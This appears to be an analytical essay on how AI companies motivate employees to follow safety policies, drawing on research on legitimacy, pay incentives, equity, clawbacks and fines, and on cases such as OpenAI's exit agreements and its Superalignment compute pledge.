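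The psychologist Tom Tyler (2005), in *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, separates shared values from legitimacy as motives for following rules. He uses "value congruence" to mean that employees see company policy as consistent with their own moral values, and "legitimacy" to mean that they believe the organisation is entitled to have its rules obeyed. A company can have either without the other. For example, staff may share its concern about dangerous AI but think that the executive who wrote a rule knows too little to set it.

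Some evidence on colleagues' disapproval comes from research on corporate crime. In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) gave business managers short fictional scenarios and asked whether they would take part in two types of environmental offence. Credible legal penalties and the prospect that people who mattered to the manager inside the firm would find out were among the most effective deterrents. The study measured stated intentions about crimes, and an engineer who skips a safety test has usually committed no crime. Still, the result suggests that a company can benefit from making breaches visible to the people whose opinion the engineer values.

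### Tyler and Blader's surveys

Tyler and the management scholar Steven Blader compared legitimacy and shared values with rewards and punishments in *Can businesses effectively regulate employee conduct?* (2005). Their first survey covered 540 people, from clerks to managers, in a US division of a multinational bank. On average, respondents had spent 13 years at the bank and earned $84,000. The second survey covered 4,430 employees at a wide variety of US companies. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Employee Rule Adherence*, it also included 831 supervisors, who rated how well their own staff followed rules.

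Employees rated how often they engaged in three kinds of conduct, from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). Compliance meant following their supervisor's policies, deference meant following policies even when nobody would know, and rule-breaking meant ignoring rules or instructions. Tyler and Blader measured legitimacy by asking whether employees agreed with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified". They measured shared values by asking whether employees found their own values very similar to the company's. They measured incentives by asking how closely supervisors watched for rule-following and how much it would hurt to be caught breaking a rule. They also tested these two incentives together, since a harsh penalty may matter little to someone who doesn't expect to be caught.

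At the bank, legitimacy and shared values predicted conduct better than incentives did. In the national survey, both were again related to compliance, deference and rule-breaking, and legitimacy seemed to have a somewhat stronger effect than shared values. But incentives mattered more than they had at the bank. Employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour complied more, deferred more and broke fewer rules, while the consequences they expected had only small effects on compliance and rule-breaking. When Tyler and Blader compared the combined influence of each set of motives, legitimacy and values mattered more for deference and rule-breaking, and incentives mattered more for ordinary compliance.

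That exception is useful to an AI company. A manager can easily see whether a team filed its test results by Friday, so monitoring should work well there. But if an engineer sees a worrying answer from a model and doesn't report it, nobody may ever find out, so the company has to depend on deference in such cases.

Tyler attributes around 10% of the variation in employee behaviour to incentives, a figure from the pair's earlier workplace research. The other 90% also includes the effects of personality, the nature of the job, chance and measurement error, so it can't all be attributed to values.

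The main weakness of these surveys is that the same people described both their attitudes and their conduct. Someone who wants to look like a good employee will give flattering answers about both, which makes the two appear connected. The legitimacy question makes this worse, because a person who thinks disobedience is seldom justified is almost bound to report obeying. Tyler and Blader collected the supervisors' ratings to meet this objection, and they still concluded that legitimacy and values generally mattered more. But supervisors can hardly know what employees do when nobody is watching, so their ratings are least informative about deference, where values are supposed to matter most. The surveys also cannot show whether the values or the compliance came first, because people who have followed a firm's rules for 13 years may have come to believe in them along the way.

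Tyler argues that fair procedures produce both legitimacy and a sense of shared values. Employees judge fairness by how the organisation makes decisions and how it treats people, based on both its formal rules and their own supervisor's behaviour. A researcher who is denied access to model weights should accept the refusal more readily if the security team gives its reasons, hears an objection and applies the same test to executives.

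The Institute for Public Relations goes further, concluding that companies cannot combine the two approaches because surveillance may undermine people's own motivation. This resembles Etzioni's claim that two kinds of power neutralise each other. Tyler (2014) is more moderate in *Reducing corporate criminality*, saying that companies nearly always have both norms and penalties and that the balance between them matters. He also concedes that nobody knows how much wrongdoing would occur without any risk of punishment. One thief is enough to steal a model's weights, so a company would be reckless to give up monitoring there as a gesture of trust. It can make monitoring less insulting by applying it to everyone, including the chief executive, under a rule that staff can read.

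### Ethics staff with values but little authority

Tyler and Blader's respondents were mostly deciding whether to follow rules that someone else had the power to set. Staff who work on AI ethics have often known what they want colleagues to do but lacked the power to require it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

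Most of the ethics workers found product teams agreeable. One described engineers who all said they were happy to help. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff had to persuade them to spend some on a new dataset or a fairness test. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team in delaying a launch. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

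The companies' performance measures also favoured commercial goals over ethics. Teams had quarterly targets for measures such as revenue and monthly users, but engineers who asked whether they needed a fairness score of 80% or 85% often got no clear answer because none existed. Reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. An intern at one company had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem close to a launch and saw nothing that would protect him if he reported it.

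These teams lacked legitimacy as rule-makers. Their colleagues valued fairness but did not think the fairness team was entitled to stop a product. One director who did not work on ethics told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that such issues "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His case suggests that a company cannot infer much from staff's approval of its values and has to see what they do when those values require them to give something up.

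The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness at large firms, not on catastrophic risk at companies whose leaders often discuss it. A safety framework can also supply some of what they lacked, such as a named executive and a required test before release. Several interviewees wanted a similar mandatory review early in development and thought ethics workers also needed the authority to require changes before a launch.

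### When staff hold the company to its mission

People hired for their commitment to a company's mission will also judge the company by that mission. If leaders weaken a promise to pause dangerous work, staff who merely accept the leaders' authority will follow the new version, but staff who joined because of the promise have a reason to oppose the change.

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). A copy of the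 signatory list from that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later passed 1,300.

Company leaders were among the signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also published a statement in support. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories addressed their request to the government and asked nothing of their employers. The Decoder also points out that they disagreed among themselves and that the text did not call for a pause. Nearly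 a thousand Google and OpenAI employees put more direct pressure on their employers in a different letter, urging them to resist US military demands for looser limits on the use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Anthropic is far smaller than Google, yet nearly half of the signatures on the July statement came from Anthropic. Hiring for mission could explain that, but so could peer pressure, because Anthropic employees may find it awkward not to sign a public list that their chief executive has signed. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so some of them may have expected signing to hurt them even with senior leaders on the list.

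Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, went much further in September. After three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, he resigned publicly, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

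Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), but it is harder to show that they changed what either company did. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research after Coxon left, but Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Altman had told reporters the same week that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a month after its chief scientist signed the July statement. This was consistent with the statement, which only asked for tools, and it shows how little the signatures bound anyone.

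Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or skip oversight steps later. He therefore had no breach to report through a noncompliance channel like the one in Anthropic's RSP. He objected to the company's strategy, and an employee can disagree with strategy while following every rule.

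Such a resignation also removes someone whose disapproval might have discouraged colleagues from breaking safety policies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon with earlier critics such as Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. By July 2026 Leike was signing as an Anthropic employee. If people committed to safety keep leaving one company for another, peer pressure in favour of safety will weaken at the company they leave, just when its critics think it needs more.

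### How a mission can excuse exceptions

Coxon's description of Anthropic gives a reason not to rely on shared purpose at all. If staff believe the world is safer with their company in the lead, delay also looks dangerous to them. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that colleagues had described the next year or two to him as "crunch time for humanity". Someone who believes that may regard a three-day wait for approval as a risk to everyone.

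Dahling et al. studied "pro-social rule breaking", in which employees deliberately break a rule to benefit the organisation or the people it serves, such as by working more efficiently or helping a colleague. An AI researcher might, for example, copy model weights to an unapproved machine because the approved one is busy and the model's biological-weapons test is due in the morning. The researcher already agrees completely with the safety policy's aim, and fear of disapproval won't help much, because colleagues who share that aim may admire the effort. The researcher's only reason to wait is respect for the rule-maker's authority.

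There is less evidence that a shared mission silences doubt. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. But fear of AI is close to an official belief at Anthropic, and voicing it probably does little harm to a senior researcher's standing among colleagues. A junior engineer might find it harder to argue in a team meeting that the company should stop racing, or that the danger is exaggerated.

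Anthropic's RSP has one check on the reasoning that Coxon and Marks described. A Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals needs extra approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This check applies to the company's formal decisions and does not cover the researcher with the unapproved machine, who can make the same argument privately and act on it overnight.

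## Pay, promotion and equity

A researcher who copies model weights to an unapproved machine overnight may have both money and a mission at stake. If part of the researcher's bonus depends on the launch date, waiting for approval can cost them money. Pay can support a safety rule by penalizing violations, or undercut it by penalizing compliance. Because companies tend to reward what they can measure, they can easily end up doing both.

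### Rewarding what is easy to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model gives the worker several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, whereas most earlier models of performance pay had only one. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others, because time spent on them means giving up some of the bonus. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get better scores but less of the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests don't measure.

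Suppose an engineer on a flat salary divides the week between preparing releases, worth $100 an hour to the company, and testing models carefully, worth $160 an hour. The company can count releases but can't tell a careful test from a hasty one. It introduces a bonus for releases, and the engineer spends eight more hours a week on them, taking four from testing and four from evenings. The company gains $800 from the extra release work and loses $640 from the missed testing, so it is $160 ahead before it pays for the evenings. If careful testing were worth $250 an hour, the company would lose $1,000 and end up $200 behind, but it would see only that releases had sped up.

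The same numbers give the best size for the bonus. Each extra hour on releases displaces half an hour of testing, so if the company can measure release work perfectly:

best bonus per release hour = value of a release hour − ½ × value of a testing hour

| Value of a testing hour | Testing value lost per extra release hour | Best bonus per release hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 |
| $160 | $80 | $20 |
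| $200 | $100 | $0 |
| $300 | $150 | −$50 |

In the last row, the company would do better to charge the engineer for speed or, more realistically, to limit the number of releases. Holmström and Milgrom's full formula also accounts for luck. If a data centre failure can delay a release, a bonus exposes the engineer to a risk that the company has to pay them to accept. Where the best bonus is positive, this risk makes it even smaller.

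Holmström and Milgrom therefore suggest weakening the incentive on the measurable task, or removing it if necessary. They thought this could explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even where the employer can measure part of their output. The remedy works only if people do some careful work without extra pay for it. That is plausible for researchers hired for their concern about AI, but less so for someone paid a few cents per labelled answer. They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. An AI company follows this advice when it gives evaluations to a separate team with no stake in the launch date.

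Paying staff directly for safety work has the same problem. A bonus for finishing evaluations on time might have prevented Anthropic's three-day delay in its first year under the RSP, but it would also have given testers a reason to skip basic techniques, which were already missing from some of that year's evaluations.

Promotion can distort effort too. A promotion committee can judge a launch by its product, users and date, but an evaluation that finds no danger produces much the same report whether the tester was thorough or careless. A company could have a second tester repeat a sample of the work before the committee meets. This is slow and expensive, but it makes the quality of testing partly measurable, so the company can reward testing without encouraging haste.

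### What equity rewards

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 for a workforce of about 4,000, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). After adjusting for inflation, that average was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology firms in the year before they listed on the stock market. OpenAI's total stock-based pay came to roughly 46% of its revenue. The company was competing for staff with Meta, which had offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI also dropped a rule that employees had to stay for six months before their equity began to vest, or become theirs to keep.

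An employee with $1.5 million in company stock loses $150,000 if its value falls by 10%. Stock gives all staff an interest in the company's success, but it gives most of them very little reason to break any particular rule, because one engineer who skips a test hardly affects the company's value. The conflict of interest is much stronger for the few people whose decisions could affect that value, such as the evaluator who has to report that a flagship model has crossed a dangerous threshold and the executives who then decide whether to release it.

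Equity can also favour caution, since a serious accident would hurt the share price. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Some staff may also have sold shares before an accident happens. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer valued the company at $61.5 billion. By October 2026, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, roughly 24 times the 2025 figure. Staff who sold the maximum in 2025 would keep that money even if a later model was delayed, but they still held most of their shares, whose value depended on the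 next model.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has grappled with what could happen when its staff become extremely rich. Their wealth can strengthen or weaken the company's control over them. Engineers with large unsold holdings have more to lose from a halted release, but those who have already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to refuse an order or resign in protest, and the threat of losing a salary matters less to them.

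Anthropic has also tied some voting power to charitable giving. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a stock market listing, describes a class of shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity. The pledge weakens an employee's personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it, because the employee's chosen charity still gains when the price rises.

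### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some critics want AI companies to pay only cash to risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. An evaluator who earns the same amount whether or not the model is released has less reason to bias the result.

A company that raises billions can afford to pay its evaluators in cash instead of stock. Suppose a researcher earns $850,000 a year, two-thirds of it in stock. Replacing the stock with cash would cost the company about $570,000 a year. That comes to roughly $570 million for a thousand researchers, but only about $28 million for a team of 50 evaluators. The evaluators might want more cash than that, because they would be giving up the chance of a very large gain.

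Another argument for giving evaluators equity is that it makes their warnings more persuasive. If a person with $5 million in shares recommends stopping a release, colleagues can see that the recommendation is sincere, because the evaluator stands to lose money. They may also listen more readily to someone who shares their financial stake than to a team on separate pay, whom they might treat as outsiders. Persuasion probably does matter, because procedures at AI companies are not reliable enough to ensure that warnings are judged on evidence alone. But equity can strengthen a warning only if the evaluator gives one, and it might instead lead the evaluator to describe a borderline result as reassuring.

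Cash seems a better choice than equity for the small group who write the assessments, although it would not make them independent. They would still depend on the company for their jobs, might own shares from an earlier role, and would report to executives who hold far more. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If it includes every researcher who contributes a test, the cost rises quickly. If it includes only the people who sign the report, the researchers who supply their data still hold stock. Moving between teams would also become awkward, because researchers would have to change how they are paid each time.

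Anthropic already applies the principle to one overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's filing calls the Trust's members "financially disinterested trustees". Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside directors, by contrast, will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock, under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026. About three-quarters of their pay will then be stock. The policy covers Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee when the company filed.

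### Pay tied to security or safety

A company can keep paying people in stock and still make part of their pay depend on safety. The best-documented example, at Microsoft, covers cybersecurity in general, and protecting AI models is only one part of that.

In 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine one-third of the "individual performance" portion of senior executives' bonuses. The change followed a series of breaches, including a 2023 intrusion into the company's Exchange email service, that had drawn heavy criticism in Washington. ITPro reports that the board's compensation committee was to review each executive's security work and consider an independent third party's opinion.

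The company extended the idea to its whole workforce that summer. Its chief people officer, Kathleen Hogan, told staff in a memo that security would be a "core priority" in everyone's performance reviews, and that they should put "security above all else" in any trade-off. Personnel Today reports that neglecting security could affect promotions, merit-based pay rises and bonuses. Microsoft didn't specify how much this would affect pay, according to GeekWire, so an engineer could not compare it with the reward for shipping a feature on time. Microsoft has kept the requirement. When it stopped making diversity and inclusion mandatory in reviews in late 2025, security became the only priority that every employee had to include, People Matters reports.

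Microsoft publicly explained how it calculated chief executive Satya Nadella's bonus for the year to June 2025 in its 2025 proxy statement, which US public companies send shareholders before their annual vote. Financial results counted for 70% of the bonus, while security, culture, and a category covering products and customers counted for 10% each. Nadella's target bonus was 300% of his salary, or $7.5 million, so the security portion was worth $750,000 at target. The board scored him at 140% for security, out of a possible 200%, which raised that portion to $1.05 million. GeekWire puts the whole bonus at $9.56 million.

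Nadella's total pay that year was $96.4 million, so a score of zero for security would have cost him about 1.1% of it. Most of the rest came from stock awards with a target value of $50 million. Four measures of revenue growth determined how much stock he earned, and Microsoft could then adjust the result based on how its shares had performed against the market. One measure, revenue from Xbox content and services, had a weight of 15%, worth $7.5 million at target. Microsoft was offering its chief executive ten times as much for growth in video games as for security. On Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, the rewards for growth matter as much as the reward for security, because they determine what an executive gives up by spending time on security.

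Microsoft's board used its own judgement to set the security score. It cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, which measures effort, and "quantifiable progress" in areas such as protecting identity systems, but it gave no figures for that progress. Using judgement avoids rewarding a crude count, such as the number of flaws fixed, but leaves shareholders little to check the score against. People outside Microsoft can't tell from the score whether the bonus changed what any executive did.

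Nadella's pay fell by about 6% the following year, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus.

Few other companies mention AI in their pay plans. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by Pat Haggerty of the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, describes a review of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026. The review found that 58 companies, about 2%, included AI in executive incentives in some form. Only about seven of these (12%) used an explicit AI measure. Another 60% included AI in broader technology or transformation goals, and 28% considered it when assessing individual executives.

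Most of these companies were rewarding the adoption of AI. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social measure in its bonus plan with one for AI adoption and use, weighted at about 5%. A few plans addressed risk. One organisation expected an executive to set guidelines for AI use and manage the associated risks. Haggerty warns that a deployment target may reward executives for rolling out tools that hardly anyone uses. A safety target could fail similarly if it rewarded executives just for holding training sessions or publishing guidelines.

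Press accounts of Anthropic's filing mention no safety condition on executive pay, although the company was founded on safety. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, including $9.26 million in stock awards and $4.03 million in options. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, most of the executives' target pay is equity that vests over time, which Anthropic says is meant to retain them and align them with long-term shareholder value. Awards granted in 2026 also had a performance condition, tied to the stock market listing taking effect.

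No leading AI company appears to disclose executive pay that depends on following its safety framework. Boards can tie pay to non-financial goals, however. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*.

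A badly chosen safety condition could still do harm. If executives lost money whenever staff reported a breach, they would gain by discouraging reports. A board could instead tie part of executives' pay to outcomes an outsider can verify, such as whether the company published each Risk Report on time and fixed the problems an external reviewer found. The board would also have to stop executives from choosing a lenient reviewer or moving the deadline.

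### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI tied equity that staff had already earned to their silence after leaving. On May 17, 2024, days after chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike had left, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually restrictive agreement. It barred them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

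When OpenAI employees received equity, they accepted terms that let the company cancel it unless they signed a "release of claims" within 60 days of leaving. A release of this kind is normally a promise not to sue, but the one OpenAI sent departing staff also contained a promise not to disparage the company. An employee could therefore spend years earning equity without having seen the non-disparagement condition.

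Piper published another report on May 22, based on leaked documents. Some former employees had been given only seven days to sign, and when one asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company replied that refusing to sign could affect the person's equity. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could sell their equity for cash. This was a serious threat in itself, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on any market and those excluded could be left with equity they couldn't sell.

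Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left that April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman wrote publicly on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the provision an embarrassment and said he had not known about it. Piper's second report complicated his claim not to have known, because he had signed incorporation documents that gave the company these powers, and senior executives had signed letters to departing staff that spelled out the 60-day condition. Altman could have signed the documents without reading every clause, but he was still responsible for them.

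On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his. It released them from the promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them, and said it would remove the terms from its exit papers.

If Altman's account is right, OpenAI influenced its former staff without ever carrying out the threat. This was remunerative power in Etzioni's sense, and it required only that people believe the company might use it. It is unknown how many stayed silent because of it, since those who signed could not say so. The effect on safety policies is clearer, because former employees are among the few people who know whether a company ran its required tests and can describe what happened without risking their jobs. The exit terms gave them a new reason to keep quiet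 when they no longer had a job to lose. OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first report, which suggests it could not keep them once they were public.

### Clawbacks

A company can also recover pay from people who broke its rules, which is known as a clawback. The US Department of Justice encourages clawbacks. Prosecutors use its guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, to judge a company's internal controls when deciding how to treat the company in a criminal case. Under a March 2023 revision, they ask whether the company has a policy for recovering pay after misconduct and whether it has enforced that policy. They also ask about deferred bonuses, and about promotions and rewards for people who improve compliance.

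That same month, the department began a three-year pilot programme that made clawbacks profitable. A company that admitted a crime and recovered pay from the employees responsible could keep the money and subtract the same amount from its fine. If it recovered $1 million, it was $2 million better off than if it had let the employees keep their bonuses. If it tried in good faith and failed, prosecutors could still reduce the fine by up to 25% of the amount it had sought, or $250,000 in this example. Companies that settled cases under the programme also had to include compliance criteria in their bonus systems.

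An AI company would seldom come under these rules for breaking its own safety framework, because such a breach usually isn't a crime. Stock exchange rules don't cover such breaches either. Nasdaq, where Anthropic applied to list its shares, requires companies to recover executives' incentive pay if corrected accounts show they received too much. That rule covers pay based on financial results, not stock that vests simply because an executive stays, and skipping a safety test would not trigger it.

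A company could write its own clawback for safety breaches, but getting money back is difficult. The employee may have spent it, and California generally forbids employers to take back wages they have already paid. Deferring pay is easier. A company could hold back part of an executive's stock for three years after a model's release and cancel it if an investigation found that the executive had concealed a dangerous test result. The delay is useful because the company may not discover a flaw in an evaluation until long after it has paid the launch bonus. Deferral also makes the company less attractive to recruits, and OpenAI has competed for them by letting equity vest sooner.

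The terms would need to specify which conduct puts the money at risk and who decides. OpenAI's provision was also a clawback, and it punished people for what they might say about the company.

### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also backfire if they are too small. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres did not introduce a fine.

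Late collections at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level. The other four centres saw no such rise. In the seventeenth week the six centres abolished the fine, but parents kept coming late about as often as when it was in force.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Alternatively, they may have been unsure how the centre would react to repeated lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was quite mild. Either explanation could account for the lasting change, since parents would still see lateness as a purchase, or still know that the centre was lenient, after the fine ended. Larger fines could work under either explanation, and a charge of 500 shekels would presumably have made most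 parents arrive on time.

An AI company could make the same mistake by taking $1,000 from a team's bonus pool for each overdue evaluation. A product manager who expects to earn the company $1 million by launching a week early would gladly accept the deduction, and might stop feeling obliged to apologise to the evaluation team. The manager would also learn that the only penalty for a late evaluation is $1,000.

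Government fines can set a price for companies in the same way. California's maximum fine for violating a framework is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion revenue figure that thezvi cites. The publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Inside a company, a skipped test may never become public, but managers can avoid putting a price on skipping it by holding the launch until the test is finished.

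## Budgets, computing power and staff time

A company that requires staff to finish a test before a launch also has to give them the resources to finish it. Suppose a biological-weapons evaluation takes 4,800 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). A team with 40 chips can finish in five days. If a product team borrows 30 of those chips just before the launch, the test takes 20 days. The testers can then delay the launch, miss the deadline or shorten the test, and colleagues are least likely to notice a shortened test.

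Money can't always speed up a test. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer determine how much its models add to the risk of biological weapons. In its announcement of RSP 3.0, Anthropic reports that the evidence is still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

A company can use budgets to support a safety policy by funding the work the policy requires, as signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to do, or by making a team's resources depend on compliance. A product team that loses computing time for skipping a safety review may comply next time, but a testing team that loses chips for missing a deadline will probably miss the next one too. Companies should therefore fund safety tests unconditionally and apply any conditions to the teams that want to launch.

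### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to fund safety work. On July 5, 2023, it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the opening paragraph, right after introducing the team, the company says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power). Further down, it adds "over the next four years", gives the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and says it expects many teams to contribute.

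OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023, but many readers missed the words "to date". The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Tech Brew still described the pledge that way in 2026. The difference matters because AI companies' computing power grows very fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year. The table compares two readings of the pledge, assuming that OpenAI's capacity started at 100 units and grew at that rate throughout.

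| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total capacity | Share if safety gets 20 units every year | Share if safety gets 5 units every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. All six said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

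OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

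Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. If they are right, the team's access to chips depended on internal politics, and the public promise did little to secure it.

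Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its roughly 25 remaining members other jobs in the company. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. That might have given them access to a larger pool of chips, but it also removed the one unit whose allocation anybody could easily compare with the pledge.

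In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI wrote that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company over several years, and that it was still upholding the commitment. The second version in the 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it mentions many teams. But that version was about controlling superintelligence, which is much narrower than "AI safety", a label that a company can apply to a lot of ordinary product work. OpenAI's reading also gave it until July 2027 to deliver, so nobody could have proved a breach in 2024.

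In an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

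The low percentage isn't conclusive. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by early 2024, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the July 2023 base, which is not far from 5% a year. Murati's reported remark is stronger evidence against OpenAI, because if she thought the promise was unrealistic, the company was presumably not saving compute to deliver in the fourth year. OpenAI appears never to have published a count of the compute it delivered, which would resolve the question.

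### Writing a pledge that people can check

OpenAI could have written, for example (the numbers are invented), that it had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 5, 2023, and that the Superalignment team would receive 20 million of them by July 2027, at 1.25 million a quarter. It could also have named the vice president of research as responsible for delivering them and promised to publish the total every quarter.

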